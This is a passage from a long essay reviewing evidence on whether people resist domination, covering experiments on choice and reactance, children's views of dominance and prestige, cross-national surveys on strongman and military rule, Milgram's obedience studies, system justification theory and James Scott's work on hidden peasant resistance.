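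These results suggest that people in more collectivistic cultures do react against control, but that researchers may miss this if they threaten only personal freedoms. In Norenzayan and Heine's terms, reactance could serve the same purpose in different cultures but have different triggers. However, the comparisons cover only a few populations, and most rely on people's reports of how they would feel in an imagined situation.

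People also feel reactance only over freedoms they think they have. Someone who has never been free to choose a job or a spouse may feel no urge to claim that freedom when a parent decides for them. The theory doesn't predict that such a person would resist, but their lack of reactance would not show that they are content.

The best-known evidence that some people are happy to let others choose comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999). They gave anagrams to European American and Asian American children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose which set of anagrams to do, some were told that the experimenter had chosen for them, and some were told that their mothers had. The European American children solved the most anagrams, and played with them longest afterwards, when they had chosen for themselves. The Asian American children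 did best when they thought their mothers had chosen, less well when they chose for themselves, and worst when they thought the experimenter had chosen.

In a second study, older children played a computer game that taught mathematics. The players, their classmates or unfamiliar children chose trivial details of the game, such as how a spaceship looked. The Asian American children learned most when their classmates had chosen, and the European American children learned most when they had chosen for themselves.

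In these studies, Asian American children did worse when a stranger chose for them than when they chose for themselves, so they cared who was in charge. They accepted, and even liked, choices made by people they were close to. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one many writers have drawn from them, that the wish to choose for oneself is a Western value.

Later work with Chinese children makes closeness look more important than culture. In *Who Makes the Choice?*, Bao and Lam (2008) ran three experiments with 160 children in total, aged about 11. The children either chose a task themselves or had a mother or teacher choose it. Children who felt distant from the adult were more motivated when they chose for themselves, but having a choice mattered less to those who felt close. A researcher who looked only at average scores could miss this effect, because including the children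 who felt close would partly hide it.

A mother has a great deal of unchecked power over a seven-year-old, so these children were dominated in Pettit's sense, and many of them didn't mind. This counts against the view that people object to all serious power over them, even when the person holding it is kind. But a child may welcome a mother's choice of anagrams because she has usually chosen well and little depends on it. The studies do not show that the same child would let her choose a career for them, or would still trust her after she had chosen badly.

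### Toddlers, schoolchildren and bullies

An aversion that appears in very young children is less likely to come from schooling or political ideas, though two-year-olds have already learned a lot from the people around them. At ten months, infants expect a larger character to win when two characters block each other's way. At 17 months, they expect a high-ranking character to receive more. These results show that infants recognise rank, but don't show how infants feel about it.

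In *Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force* (Thomas, Thomsen and colleagues, 2018), toddlers aged 21 to 31 months watched two puppets try to cross a stage in opposite directions. In one version, one puppet gave way to the other, and 20 of 23 toddlers afterwards reached for the puppet that had got its way. In another version, one puppet won by knocking the other down, and 18 of 22 toddlers reached for the loser. Five further experiments ruled out some simpler explanations.

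So toddlers like someone who wins because others give way, which adults might call prestige, and avoid someone who wins by force. The idea of an aversion to domination depends on a similar distinction. But the toddlers were only watching. They may avoid a puppet that hits because hitting is unpleasant or because they could be hit next, and neither reason requires them to object to being under another's power.

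Infants of 21 months also expect people to obey a bully less faithfully than a respected leader. In *Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies* (Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian, 2018), infants saw either a character whom others respected or one who hit them and whom they feared. The infants expected the others to keep following the respected leader's wishes after the leader had left, but had no such expectation about the bully. Children under two therefore seem to expect fear to work less well when the feared person is absent.

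Kajanus, Afshordi and Warneken (2020) tested whether older children in different countries see bullies in the same way. In *Children's understanding of dominance and prestige in China and the UK*, they showed children aged 5 to 12 short animations about two high-ranking characters, a dominant one whom others feared and a prestigious one whom others admired. In both countries, even the five-year-olds could tell the two apart, and children got better at it with age. They knew that both characters ranked high, and that people like and approach a prestigious person but avoid a dominant one.

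When a high-ranking and a low-ranking character wanted the same thing, British and Chinese children aged 5 to 7 favoured neither as the likely winner. By ages 9 to 12, British children expected the high-ranking character to win, while Chinese children had no consistent expectation. Adults in both countries usually expected the high-ranking character to win, but Chinese adults were less sure when that character had prestige.

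Kajanus and colleagues attribute the difference to the Chinese ideal of yielding, or *rang*. In a traditional story, four-year-old Kong Rong gives the biggest pears to his older brothers because he is younger, and yields to his little brother because the little brother is younger still. During fieldwork in Nanjing, one of the researchers found that children expected peers with high prestige in particular to yield. In London, winning a conflict was a sign of high status, and children tolerated more aggressive and dominant behaviour from their peers than children in Nanjing did.

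That last finding is a reason to be cautious about assuming that people in China are more willing to accept domination. Teachers and parents in Nanjing did press children to give things up and hold back their opinions, but they put much of that pressure on the older or more popular child. Still, a child who learns to keep quiet to end a quarrel may become easier to dominate. The experiments can't settle this, because the children predicted what characters would do and didn't say what they themselves would put up with.

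How children treat one another also complicates the results with puppets. In one nursery, infants preferred to imitate high-ranking infants, and four- and five-year-olds paid more attention to dominant children and were friendlier to them. The developmental psychologist Patricia Hawley argues that young children gain influence through coercion, but that this stops working by about age eight, when helping and cooperation have largely replaced it. Six-year-olds are also more likely to choose a prestigious person than a dominant one as a friend or leader. So a toddler who reaches for the puppet on the floor may still follow coercive children for much of the next few years.

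### Low stakes and an easy way out

Very little was at stake in most of these experiments. Marczyk's participants could lose five cents, and the Hadza could gain a few banana chips. Small stakes make a weak motive easier to detect, but they can also hide a motive, because few people would start an argument over five cents. They also make the penalty for failed resistance almost nothing, since an agent who held back points did not risk a beating or a lost job. The experiments are therefore useful for finding out what people want, but poor for predicting what they will do when resistance is dangerous.

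The control was mild too. The strictest principals in Falk and Kosfeld's game could take a sixth of the agent's points only once, and everyone knew the rules. Even Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, where an experimenter ordered people to give what they thought were painful electric shocks, lasted less than an hour. None of the decision-rights experiments gave anyone the power to change the rules, punish complaints or control the same person again the next day.

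Ethics rules allow researchers to expose people to interference, distrust or a lower rank, but not to subject them to serious, unchecked power to see how they react. Participants agree to take part, and they can normally leave whenever they like. Woodburn thought that being able to leave was much of what kept the Hadza free, so an ordinary experiment gives everyone in it one of the main protections against domination.

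The range of participants is also narrow. The experiments on decision rights and forced minimums mostly used students in a few rich countries, and the widest direct comparison among them is between France and Japan. The Hadza live very differently, but their experiment measured how they felt about having less food. It didn't test whether they would give up some of that food to stop a campmate from making a choice for them.

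## Surveys on strong leaders, military rule and power at work

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do, and they can cover a degree of power that no researcher could ethically impose. Pollsters in more than a hundred countries have asked whether it would be good to have a leader who can ignore parliament, and in some countries most people say yes. That could mean that many people don't mind being dominated, that they expect the leader to dominate somebody else, or that they are afraid to give any other answer.

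### How many people approve of an unchecked leader

The most quoted recent figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?*, which draws on a survey of almost 31,000 adults in 24 countries in early 2023. Pollsters asked whether each of two systems would be a good way to govern the country, one in which "a strong leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts" and one in which "the military rules the country". Across the 24 countries, a median of 31% said at least one would be good. Support was highest in India (85%), followed by Indonesia (77%) and Mexico, and lowest in Sweden (8%).

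These figures count anyone who liked either system, so they can be much higher than support for a strong leader alone. The Wire's *India Leads in Support for Autocracy, Military Rule Among Surveyed Nations* puts support for a strong leader at 67% in India, 52% in Kenya and 51% in Indonesia. In the United States, 26% liked the idea of a strong leader and 15% liked military rule, according to The UnPopulist's *Americans May Be Turning Against Representative Democracy*.

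Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that support for a strong leader had grown in eight of the countries. The Daily Journal reported that it grew most in Mexico, by 23 points since 2017. Support for democracy also rose there, so Mexicans as a whole were evidently not giving up on democracy in favor of a strong leader.

Pew also asked people to say in their own words how democracy in their country could work better. Greece, Israel and Spain were the only countries where as many as 1% suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. Because the question was about improving democracy, the answers probably understate how many people want a strongman. Still, far more people accept an unchecked leader when a pollster asks about one than suggest the idea themselves.

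The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, has a slightly different question. It asks people to rate "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections" as very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world* quotes The Economist's analysis, in which more than two-fifths of respondents favoured such a leader and nearly a quarter favoured army rule. Only about a tenth called democracy a bad thing, which means many people must have approved of both democracy and a leader who ignores elections.

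A second article, Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy’s long-term, but fragile appeal*, reports 52% in favour of a strong leader, up from 38% in 2009. Neither number is a good estimate of world opinion. Different countries take part each time, so the average can rise without anyone changing their mind. Simply pooling everyone who gave an opinion between 2005 and 2009 also produces 38%, and the IHSN catalogue, which publishes those counts, carries a warning not to treat them as population figures. The current wave of interviews runs from 2024 to 2026, so newer figures should follow.

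Polls with almost the same wording can produce very different results. In early 2025 the British broadcaster Channel 4 publicised a poll in which 52% of Generation Z thought the country would be better off under a strong leader who didn't have to bother with parliament and elections. King's College London's *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?* (2025) pointed out that only 13% of the same generation had agreed with a very similar statement in the British Election Study's 2024 online panel.

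### Rejecting one-man rule but accepting soldiers

Afrobarometer, a research network based in Ghana, states much more plainly what people would lose under one-man rule. Its interviewers ask whether people would approve if "elections and Parliament are abolished so that the president can decide everything". They also ask about allowing only one party to hold office, and about a system in which "the army comes in to govern the country".

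The difference in wording seems to matter a great deal. In Pew's survey, about half of Kenyans liked the idea of a strong leader free from interference. But when Afrobarometer asked Kenyans in 2024 or 2025 about a president who decides everything, 91% rejected the idea (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026, *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies*). Opinion may have shifted a little between the two surveys, but more likely, many Kenyans who like a strong leader still want to be able to vote that leader out.

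The continental averages in the table below come from *African insights 2024* (Afrobarometer, 2024) and *Democracy* (Mattes, Peeraullee and Visser, 2026). The figures for Mali come from *Le soutien à la démocratie au Mali faiblit-il en faveur des alternatives* (Traoré, 2024).

| Share of people who | 39 countries, 2021–2023 | 38 countries, 2024–2025 | Mali, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a president who decides everything | 80% | 79% | 68% |
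| Reject one-party rule | 78% | 76% | 67% |
| Reject military rule | 66% | 65% | 18% |
| Prefer democracy to any other system | 66% | 64% | 39% |

Each of the first three answers is a majority view across the continent, but fewer people give all three. Mattes and colleagues found that only 36% of Africans prefer democracy and reject all three alternatives. This share ranges from 8% in Mali to 64% in Zambia. The average has fallen by 10 percentage points in a decade, which they link mainly to people's worsening opinion of their governments' performance.

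Support for elections has weakened too. Afrobarometer asks people whether their country should choose leaders through regular elections or, because elections sometimes produce bad results, adopt other methods. In the 29 countries surveyed in both 2014–2015 and 2024–2025, the share who chose elections fell from 83% to 75%. It fell by 21 points in Mali and by 23 in Eswatini, an absolute monarchy.

The steepest change was in opposition to military rule, which fell over the decade to 2021–2023 by 40 points in Mali, to 18%, and by 37 points in Burkina Faso, to 25%. (The latest round did not include Burkina Faso.) In Mali, the drop came within two years. Traoré reports that 70% of Malians opposed military rule in 2020, but by 2022, after soldiers had carried out two coups, 18% opposed it and 78% approved.

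In the same interviews, though, about two-thirds of Malians rejected a president who decides everything. Malians had protested for months against President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta over corruption, insecurity and disputed election results before the army removed him. Many may have seen the soldiers as having ended an abuse of power.

Other answers support this interpretation. Across the 39 countries, 53% said it was legitimate for the armed forces to take over when elected leaders "abuse power for their own ends". *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) found that even among people who opposed military rule, 56% would accept a coup against such leaders. They describe support for coups as a last resort for people who think courts and elections can no longer restrain a president. *West Africa can end its rash of military coups* (Graphic Online) reports that, in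 the 2024–2025 data, 71% of people would want the army to hand power back to civilians, gradually or at once. Even among the 28% who approved of military rule, 68% wanted to choose leaders through elections.

Some people who accept a coup are therefore resisting domination, roughly as a band does when it sends a strong man to deal with a bully, but the coup leader may then keep power. According to Yekple and Mitkov, coup leaders between 2002 and 2020 typically held power for 22 days before transferring it. None of those who seized power between 2020 and 2025 had restored civilian rule, although the leaders in Chad and Gabon held elections that kept them in office. Anyone who relies on the forecast that people resist domination should expect that they will sometimes do so by helping a new ruler who is harder to remove.

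Africans' views on accountability are more encouraging. Between 2011–2013 and 2021–2023, the share who would rather have a government that answers to the people than one that gets things done rose from 52% to 61%, and the share who think a president must obey the courts rose from 67% to 73%. Support for accountability grew even though many people in these countries badly need a more effective government. These questions are closer to Pettit's idea of domination than questions about democracy are, because they are about whether anyone should be able to check the ruler.

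### When one's own side holds power

In the AmericasBarometer, a regular survey led by Vanderbilt University, respondents say whether it is good to have a strong leader "even if the leader bends the rules to get things done". In 2025, 37% of Americans called this a good form of government and 37% called it a bad one, according to the Environics Institute's *Public support for autocratic leaders in Canada and the USA*. In 2021, 21% had called it good and 44% bad.

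Much of the increase came from Republicans. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026) reports that 58% of Republicans approved in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, about 34 points more than in 2023. While Joe Biden was president, Republican approval had fallen and Democratic approval had risen slightly, and by 2023 the idea was more popular among Democrats. Opinion on whether a president may close Congress and govern without it also depends on which party holds the presidency.

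These Republicans' answers depended on who was president. That makes more sense if they dislike being under a hostile leader's power and don't feel threatened by a friendly one than if they simply like being ruled. McCarthy's admirers in the 1950s had the same reason to feel safe. By Pettit's definition, the Republicans are mistaken to feel safe, because a president who can bend the rules for them can also use that power against them. Many people evidently don't feel dominated by power they expect to benefit from, even when nobody can check it.

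This pattern is weaker in Canada. About a third of people there approved of a rule-bending leader and about a third disapproved. Supporters of the governing Liberals were the most likely to approve, but the gap between the main parties was small and had narrowed since 2021. It is also uncertain whether Republicans would give up the idea under a Democratic president. Good Authority notes that the question has been asked for only a few years, and that a Democratic victory in 2028 would be a useful test.

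Approval is also lower when the question specifies which rules the leader would bend. Only small minorities in either country thought that a leader should be able to limit the opposition's voice and vote, censor critical media or ignore court decisions. Republicans were divided, but opponents of each power outnumbered supporters by 4 to 10 points. So some people who like a leader who bends the rules must be thinking of less important rules.

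Americans were even more critical of what they thought their own president was doing. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans think Trump is trying to exercise more power* reports a September 2025 survey in which 49% thought Trump was trying to use more power than earlier presidents and that this was bad for the country. Only 12% thought he was doing so and that it was good.

### Whom people expect the leader to rule

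People who say that a strong leader would be good for the country may be thinking of what the leader would do to others, such as criminals, corrupt officials or the other party. PsyPost's *Millions of Americans support arresting president's critics and suspending Congress, survey suggests* reports that in 2025 a third of American adults would have traded democracy for a leader who shared their values and interests. Many also supported arresting the president's critics, though presumably few of them expected to be arrested themselves.

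Support almost disappears when respondents can see that the leader would ignore them too. In May 2026, Verasight's *Three-quarters most support a leader who weighs everyone's opinion* offered Americans several kinds of leader. 76% chose one who takes everyone's opinion into account, 2% chose one who decides alone without consulting others, and 3% chose one who takes no one's opinion into account. The comparison favours the leader who listens, because the survey leaves out how much time listening to everyone takes in government, but 2% is still far below 37%.

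Some people think parliament or the courts have too much power. When Pew asked how to improve democracy, a 41-year-old Israeli man called for a strong leader who would not be subordinate to unelected courts. He objected to what he saw as the courts' unchecked power, but his solution was to give a leader more unchecked power.

Poorer people are more likely to approve of authoritarian systems, although they usually have less protection if the leader turns against them. In Britain, 47% of people with below-median incomes supported a strong leader or military rule, compared with 27% of the rest. Some of these respondents sound more neglected than deferential, although there are theories about why disadvantaged people accept a low rank. One of them, a 31-year-old woman, wanted politicians to listen to the working class and spend more on housing and child care. She may have been willing to give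 up parliament because she felt it had never listened to her.

None of these surveys asked people to choose between a checked leader and an unchecked one who would treat them equally well. The questions combine the leader's freedom from checks with promises of strength and efficiency, so it is hard to tell whether people approve of the lack of checks or of the promised benefits.

### What middle managers think of power at work

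The powerful person most adults deal with every day is their boss. In the mid-1990s, a research project called GLOBE asked people about unequal power in their organisations and societies. It surveyed about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, all working in financial services, food processing or telecommunications, according to Global IQ's *The GLOBE Study*. One of its nine topics was power distance, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cross-Cultural Lessons in Leadership* defines as how far members of a society expect power to be shared unequally.

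The managers rated how things are and how they should be on scales from 1 to 7. For example, they rated how far people in their society expect followers to obey a leader without question rather than speak up when they disagree, and how far people should expect this. The average score for power distance was about 5.2 for how things are and about 2.75 for how they should be. In every society, managers wanted less power distance than they had. The GLOBE Project calls power distance universally undesirable.

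This appears to be some of the broadest evidence that people dislike having others above them, but it comes from middle managers, who are an odd group to generalise from. They have both a boss and subordinates, so a manager who wants power to move down the hierarchy may want it to stop at their own level. The researchers did not survey bank cleaners or food packers. Power distance also measures how unequal power is, not whether anyone can check it. A company with many ranks may still have a strong union.

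The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose earlier study of IBM employees was GLOBE's model, disputed what the answers mean, arguing that the questions reflected the researchers' ideas more than the managers'. He had long distinguished what people think is desirable in general from what they desire for themselves. A manager can sincerely believe that followers should question their leaders and still be annoyed when their own staff question them.

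Managers also tended to want power distance to be lowest in the societies where they said it was highest, the reverse of what one would expect if values shaped practices. The economists Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn suggested in 2009 that people answer such questions by thinking about how much change they want, as a thirsty person asks for more water than someone who has just drunk. On this view, a low "should be" score shows that managers want much less inequality of power, but not how much they would be content with. That makes rankings of countries unreliable, but has less effect on the finding that managers in all 62 societies wanted to move in the same direction.

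### Answers people are afraid to give

A survey is useful only if people say what they think. Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (2026) reports that in 25 of 38 African countries, fewer than half of citizens feel completely free to do so. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, including fear of punishment. This can make support for military or strongman rule look higher or lower than it is. A Malian under a military government has a reason to praise soldiers, while a Swede may be embarrassed to tell a pollster that the country needs a strongman.

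Researchers can estimate hidden opinions with a list experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups, then show one group a short list of harmless statements and the other the same list plus one sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so the interviewer can't tell which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. The method doesn't reveal any individual's opinion, except when someone agrees with every statement on the longer list. It also needs a large sample because chance differences between the groups add a lot of noise.

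In early 2015, the political scientist Timothy Frye and three colleagues used this method in Russia. They asked people how many politicians on a list they supported. One list contained Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, and half the respondents saw Vladimir Putin's name as well. Estimated support for Putin was about 80%, compared with almost 90% when interviewers asked directly. The method itself may explain some of that gap, because people tend to undercount on longer lists. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of Putin's popularity at the time was real.

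A similar study in China found far more concealment. When Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked people directly, more than 90% expressed support for the Communist Party. Their list experiments, published in 2024, put support between 50% and 70%. They consider this an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list to hide their answers, though undercounting could also have made the estimate too low.

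These experiments measured support for particular rulers. A Russian who sincerely supports Putin may still want courts that can overrule a president, and one who secretly opposes him may want a different strongman. But the same method could help explain why approval of military rule in Mali tripled in two years while soldiers were taking power. Malians were willing to complain to interviewers, since 72% said they were dissatisfied with how democracy was working. But criticising the army takes more courage, and a list experiment could help separate relief that Keïta had gone from fear of the men who replaced him.

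## Obedience, acceptance of low rank and hidden resistance

People may hide their views when they obey an order, just as they may when they answer a pollster. A casual observer could not tell whether a clerk who does what the manager says agrees with it, fears dismissal, has given up wanting anything else, or is doing the job badly on purpose.

### Milgram's shock experiments

The most famous evidence that people submit comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a version with 40 men aged 20 to 50, who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Milgram paid each man $4.50 and told them they could keep the money whatever happened after they arrived.

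A rigged draw made each volunteer the "teacher". The "learner", an accomplice, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher was told to press the next of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, though each teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

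Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts. Psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1% of people would go that far. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and three had uncontrollable fits of laughter.

Milgram's obedience experiment is weaker evidence about domination than its fame suggests. Only the learner appeared to be under someone's power. The teacher could leave and keep the money, and the experimenter could not punish him. So the men's obedience doesn't show that they would accept being dominated. It does count against the prediction that people will resist, because most of them obeyed even though they could have refused without penalty.

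How many people obeyed in Milgram's experiments depended heavily on the details of the setup. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock level. The table gives some of the conditions.

| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Teacher hears the learner shouting in the next room | 25 of 40 |
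| All the teachers are women | 26 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The last row shows that hardly anyone wanted to give the strongest shocks, so the experimenter's instructions made a great difference. But the instructions lost most of their effect when two other teachers (both accomplices) refused first. Refusing together is a very small version of Boehm's coalition, and it fits the cost-benefit rule for resisting because refusing is easier in company.

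The experimenter's presence also mattered. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reported that when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, some teachers lied to him instead of defying him openly. They assured him they were raising the voltage but kept pressing the weakest switch.

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites a comparison that supports this reading. About 11% of people on average went to the end in conditions where they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with about 55% where stopping meant a confrontation. Milgram thought people dreaded seeming rude.

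### Other countries and other explanations

Milgram's biographer Thomas Blass compares obedience experiments like Milgram's from around the world in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50* (2011). On average, 61% of participants in American studies obeyed fully, against 66% elsewhere, and the rate did not change over time. Rates varied widely between countries. A textbook page from Maricopa Community Colleges gives 42% for India, about 50% for Spain and about 80% for Germany and Austria. The procedures also differed, so these numbers are a poor guide to national character. In a recent experiment in Poland, which stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, Grzyb and Dolinski found that 36 of 40 people in the standard role reached the end.

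Blass concludes that readiness to obey is a human universal. But roughly a third of participants refused, both in the United States and abroad, so the same averages could support a claim that disobedience is universal. Milgram's 65% obedience rate also depended on his procedure. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) draws on archival research showing that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience and edited his teaching film to play down the people who resisted.

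Milgram's own explanation was that people under an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out somebody else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that Milgram's participants were "engaged followers" who went on because they believed in the scientific purpose of the study. (This Haslam is not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.)

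Their most interesting evidence is that participants tended to go along when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. Being denied a choice may have provoked them to resist. But the experimenter used this prod only after three others had failed, so the people who heard it were already the most reluctant. Grzyb and Dolinski add that it broke the experimenter's earlier promise that participants could withdraw.

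Direct tests of engaged followership have had mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues gave people an unpleasant online task and told them it would advance either neuroscience or social science, assuming that neuroscience seems more like real science. In two studies the neuroscience group completed more of the task, but in a third the difference disappeared.

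Participants' explanations immediately after the experiment fit the theory poorly. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz's analysis of interviews with participants. Of 46 people who had obeyed to the end, 72% said at some point that they had not thought the learner was really being harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, and fewer than 25% mentioned the importance of the experiment. However, people who have just apparently harmed a stranger have an obvious motive for saying they didn't believe the harm was real.

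Researchers still disagree about how many participants believed at the time that the shocks were real. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes a study of 656 questionnaires, which found that people who believed the shocks were real were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, three researchers report instead that obedient and defiant participants had believed in the shocks to a very similar degree.

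Tapes of Milgram's sessions make the obedient participants look less devoted to science. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 sessions and checked whether participants followed the five steps required for each shock. No obedient participant followed them every time. On average, they broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shocks, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Participants who eventually quit had broken it less often, in 30.6% of theirs. Stress may account for much of this. Hollander, quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'*, also found that participants who finished had resisted the experimenter in some of the same ways as those who quit.

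No single motive explains all this. Milgram counted a man as obedient whether he believed in the experiment or wanted to stop but couldn't bring himself to say so. The man who believed in it was cooperating, which is compatible with hating to be dominated, while the man who wanted to stop was submitting against his will.

Haslam and Reicher's other experiment, the BBC Prison Study, deals more directly with domination. They randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. The earlier Stanford Prison Experiment used the same set-up, but its director, Philip Zimbardo, told the guards to make the prisoners feel powerless. Haslam and Reicher gave no such guidance. As the prisoners came to identify with one another, they successfully challenged the guards, and the men set up a more equal system. Some of the men then grew dissatisfied with it and plotted to impose a much harsher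 hierarchy. The study is limited evidence because it involved one small group of British men who knew they were on television. Still, it is a fair illustration of Boehm's view that the same people can resist domination and want to dominate.

### Do disadvantaged people defend the system?

Milgram's participants were subordinate for under an hour, while someone born poor or into a despised group has a lifetime to get used to low rank. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory in 1994 to explain why members of disadvantaged groups sometimes accept unflattering stereotypes of themselves and prefer other groups to their own. They later extended it to beliefs about whether a whole society is fair. The theory holds that people are motivated to see the social order they live under as legitimate, even when it works against them.

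The strongest version uses the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash. A cleaner who works hard and stays poor may find it painful to believe that the system is unfair and that nothing can be done about it, and easier to decide that the system is fair. The status-legitimacy hypothesis predicts that the worst-off people will defend the system more than the well-off do, because they have the most discomfort to relieve.

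Jost and three colleagues reported in 2003 that disadvantaged people in the United States sometimes supported the existing system more than advantaged people did. In surveys, poorer respondents were more likely than richer ones to say that large pay differences were necessary to make people work hard. Poorer respondents and African Americans were also more willing to limit the right of citizens and journalists to criticise the government.

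The finding has not held up well in larger samples. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested the hypothesis on 151,794 people, using two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. On average, the effect was practically zero or reversed, with higher-status people seeing the system as more legitimate. Most later national surveys have produced similar results.

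*A quarter century of system justification theory* (Jost, 2019) defends a weaker claim. It argues that the theory never required poor people to defend the system more than rich people do, only to have some motive to defend it, which competes with their own interests and their loyalty to their group. This motive should be strongest when people depend on a system, feel powerless or see no escape. *System Justification* (Jost, Liviatan and colleagues) reviews evidence that this is a real motive and not just a habit of thought, including experiments in which people defended their society more strongly after reading criticism of it.

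The weaker claim is more plausible, but surveys can hardly refute it, because almost any level of support among the poor would be consistent with it. Its prediction about dependence is easier to test. If people judge an employer's rules to be fairer once they can't afford to quit, that would be evidence for the theory.

Newer work suggests that the strong version may be right about particular hierarchies or measures of status. In a sample of 6,162 New Zealanders, Asians and Pacific Islanders rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did. They did not support the political system as a whole any more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it least. In 2020, Wenqi Li and colleagues found that people in China with less income and education justified the system more, but those who felt they ranked low justified it less.

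Even sincere support for a system may not show that people accept domination. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) reports that Americans of every status endorsed ideals such as equal opportunity more to promote a better system than to defend the one they had. Low-status people were more likely to notice that the country fell short of those ideals. People can also trust the police, or believe that pay gaps encourage effort, without wanting to live under unchecked power, just as a cleaner who thinks the economy is fair may still detest the supervisor.

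### The rice planters of Sedaka

The political scientist James Scott thought that scholars had been fooled by what poor people do in front of the powerful. For *Weapons of the Weak*, he studied a village of about 70 households in the Malaysian state of Kedah between 1978 and 1980, which he called Sedaka. Irrigation had recently allowed farmers to grow two crops of rice a year, and at first this gave the poor more work. Then the richer farmers started to hire combine harvesters, and families who had lived partly on wages from cutting and threshing lost that income. Landlords began to demand rent before the harvest instead of after it. Charity and feasts became rarer and less generous, according to a review of the book on Danny Reviews.

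There was no riot or organised protest. But the machines couldn't transplant seedlings, a job that groups of village women did by hand. Some of these groups let it be known through go-betweens that they were reluctant to plant for farmers who had hired a combine. Without announcing a boycott, they put these farmers off and worked in other fields first, while the seedlings got older. The farmers then threatened to bring in workers from outside, and the women came and planted. Because they had never openly refused, they could give in without losing their jobs.

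At night, other people in the area put sand in the combines' fuel tanks and threw batteries into irrigation ditches. Sacks of rice also went missing from the fields. Poor villagers were polite to the rich by day, but behind one wealthy landowner's back they used a nickname for him that meant "moneylender". An official on a short visit might have thought the village was content.

In a later book, *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, Scott turned this into a general theory. The "public transcript" is what subordinates and rulers say and do in front of each other, and the "hidden transcript" is what each side says when the other isn't there. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) describes the book as concerned with the indignity of subordination as well as its material harm. Scott argued against what he called the thick version of false consciousness, in which subordinates believe in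 the values that justify their position. He was more willing to accept a thin version, in which they only think their position is inevitable. This is fairly close to Jost's view that people adjust to what they can't escape, though Jost thinks they come to approve of it.

It is uncertain how far the women of Sedaka objected to domination, because they were defending their wages. The poor complained that the rich no longer gave them work, land and charity, so many of them seem to have preferred generous patrons to having none. They did object to the farmers' new power to do without them.

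The resistance achieved little, and the combines stayed. In a passage that *Thought Provokers* quotes, Scott warned against romanticising such tactics because they are unlikely to affect exploitation more than marginally. He added that landlords and officials also use them when a government policy threatens their interests.

### What would count against hidden resistance

Scott's theory can explain revolt, and it can also explain quiet as a disguise for resentment. If a poor man praises his landlord, a defender of the theory can say he is performing. If he also praises the landlord to the ethnographer, the defender can say that perhaps he doesn't trust the ethnographer yet. Somebody who steals rice may simply be hungry, but the defender can still count the theft as resistance, because Scott didn't think that hunger and resistance could be separated. A defender who uses all of these explanations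 can't learn anything from the evidence, because none of it could count against the theory.

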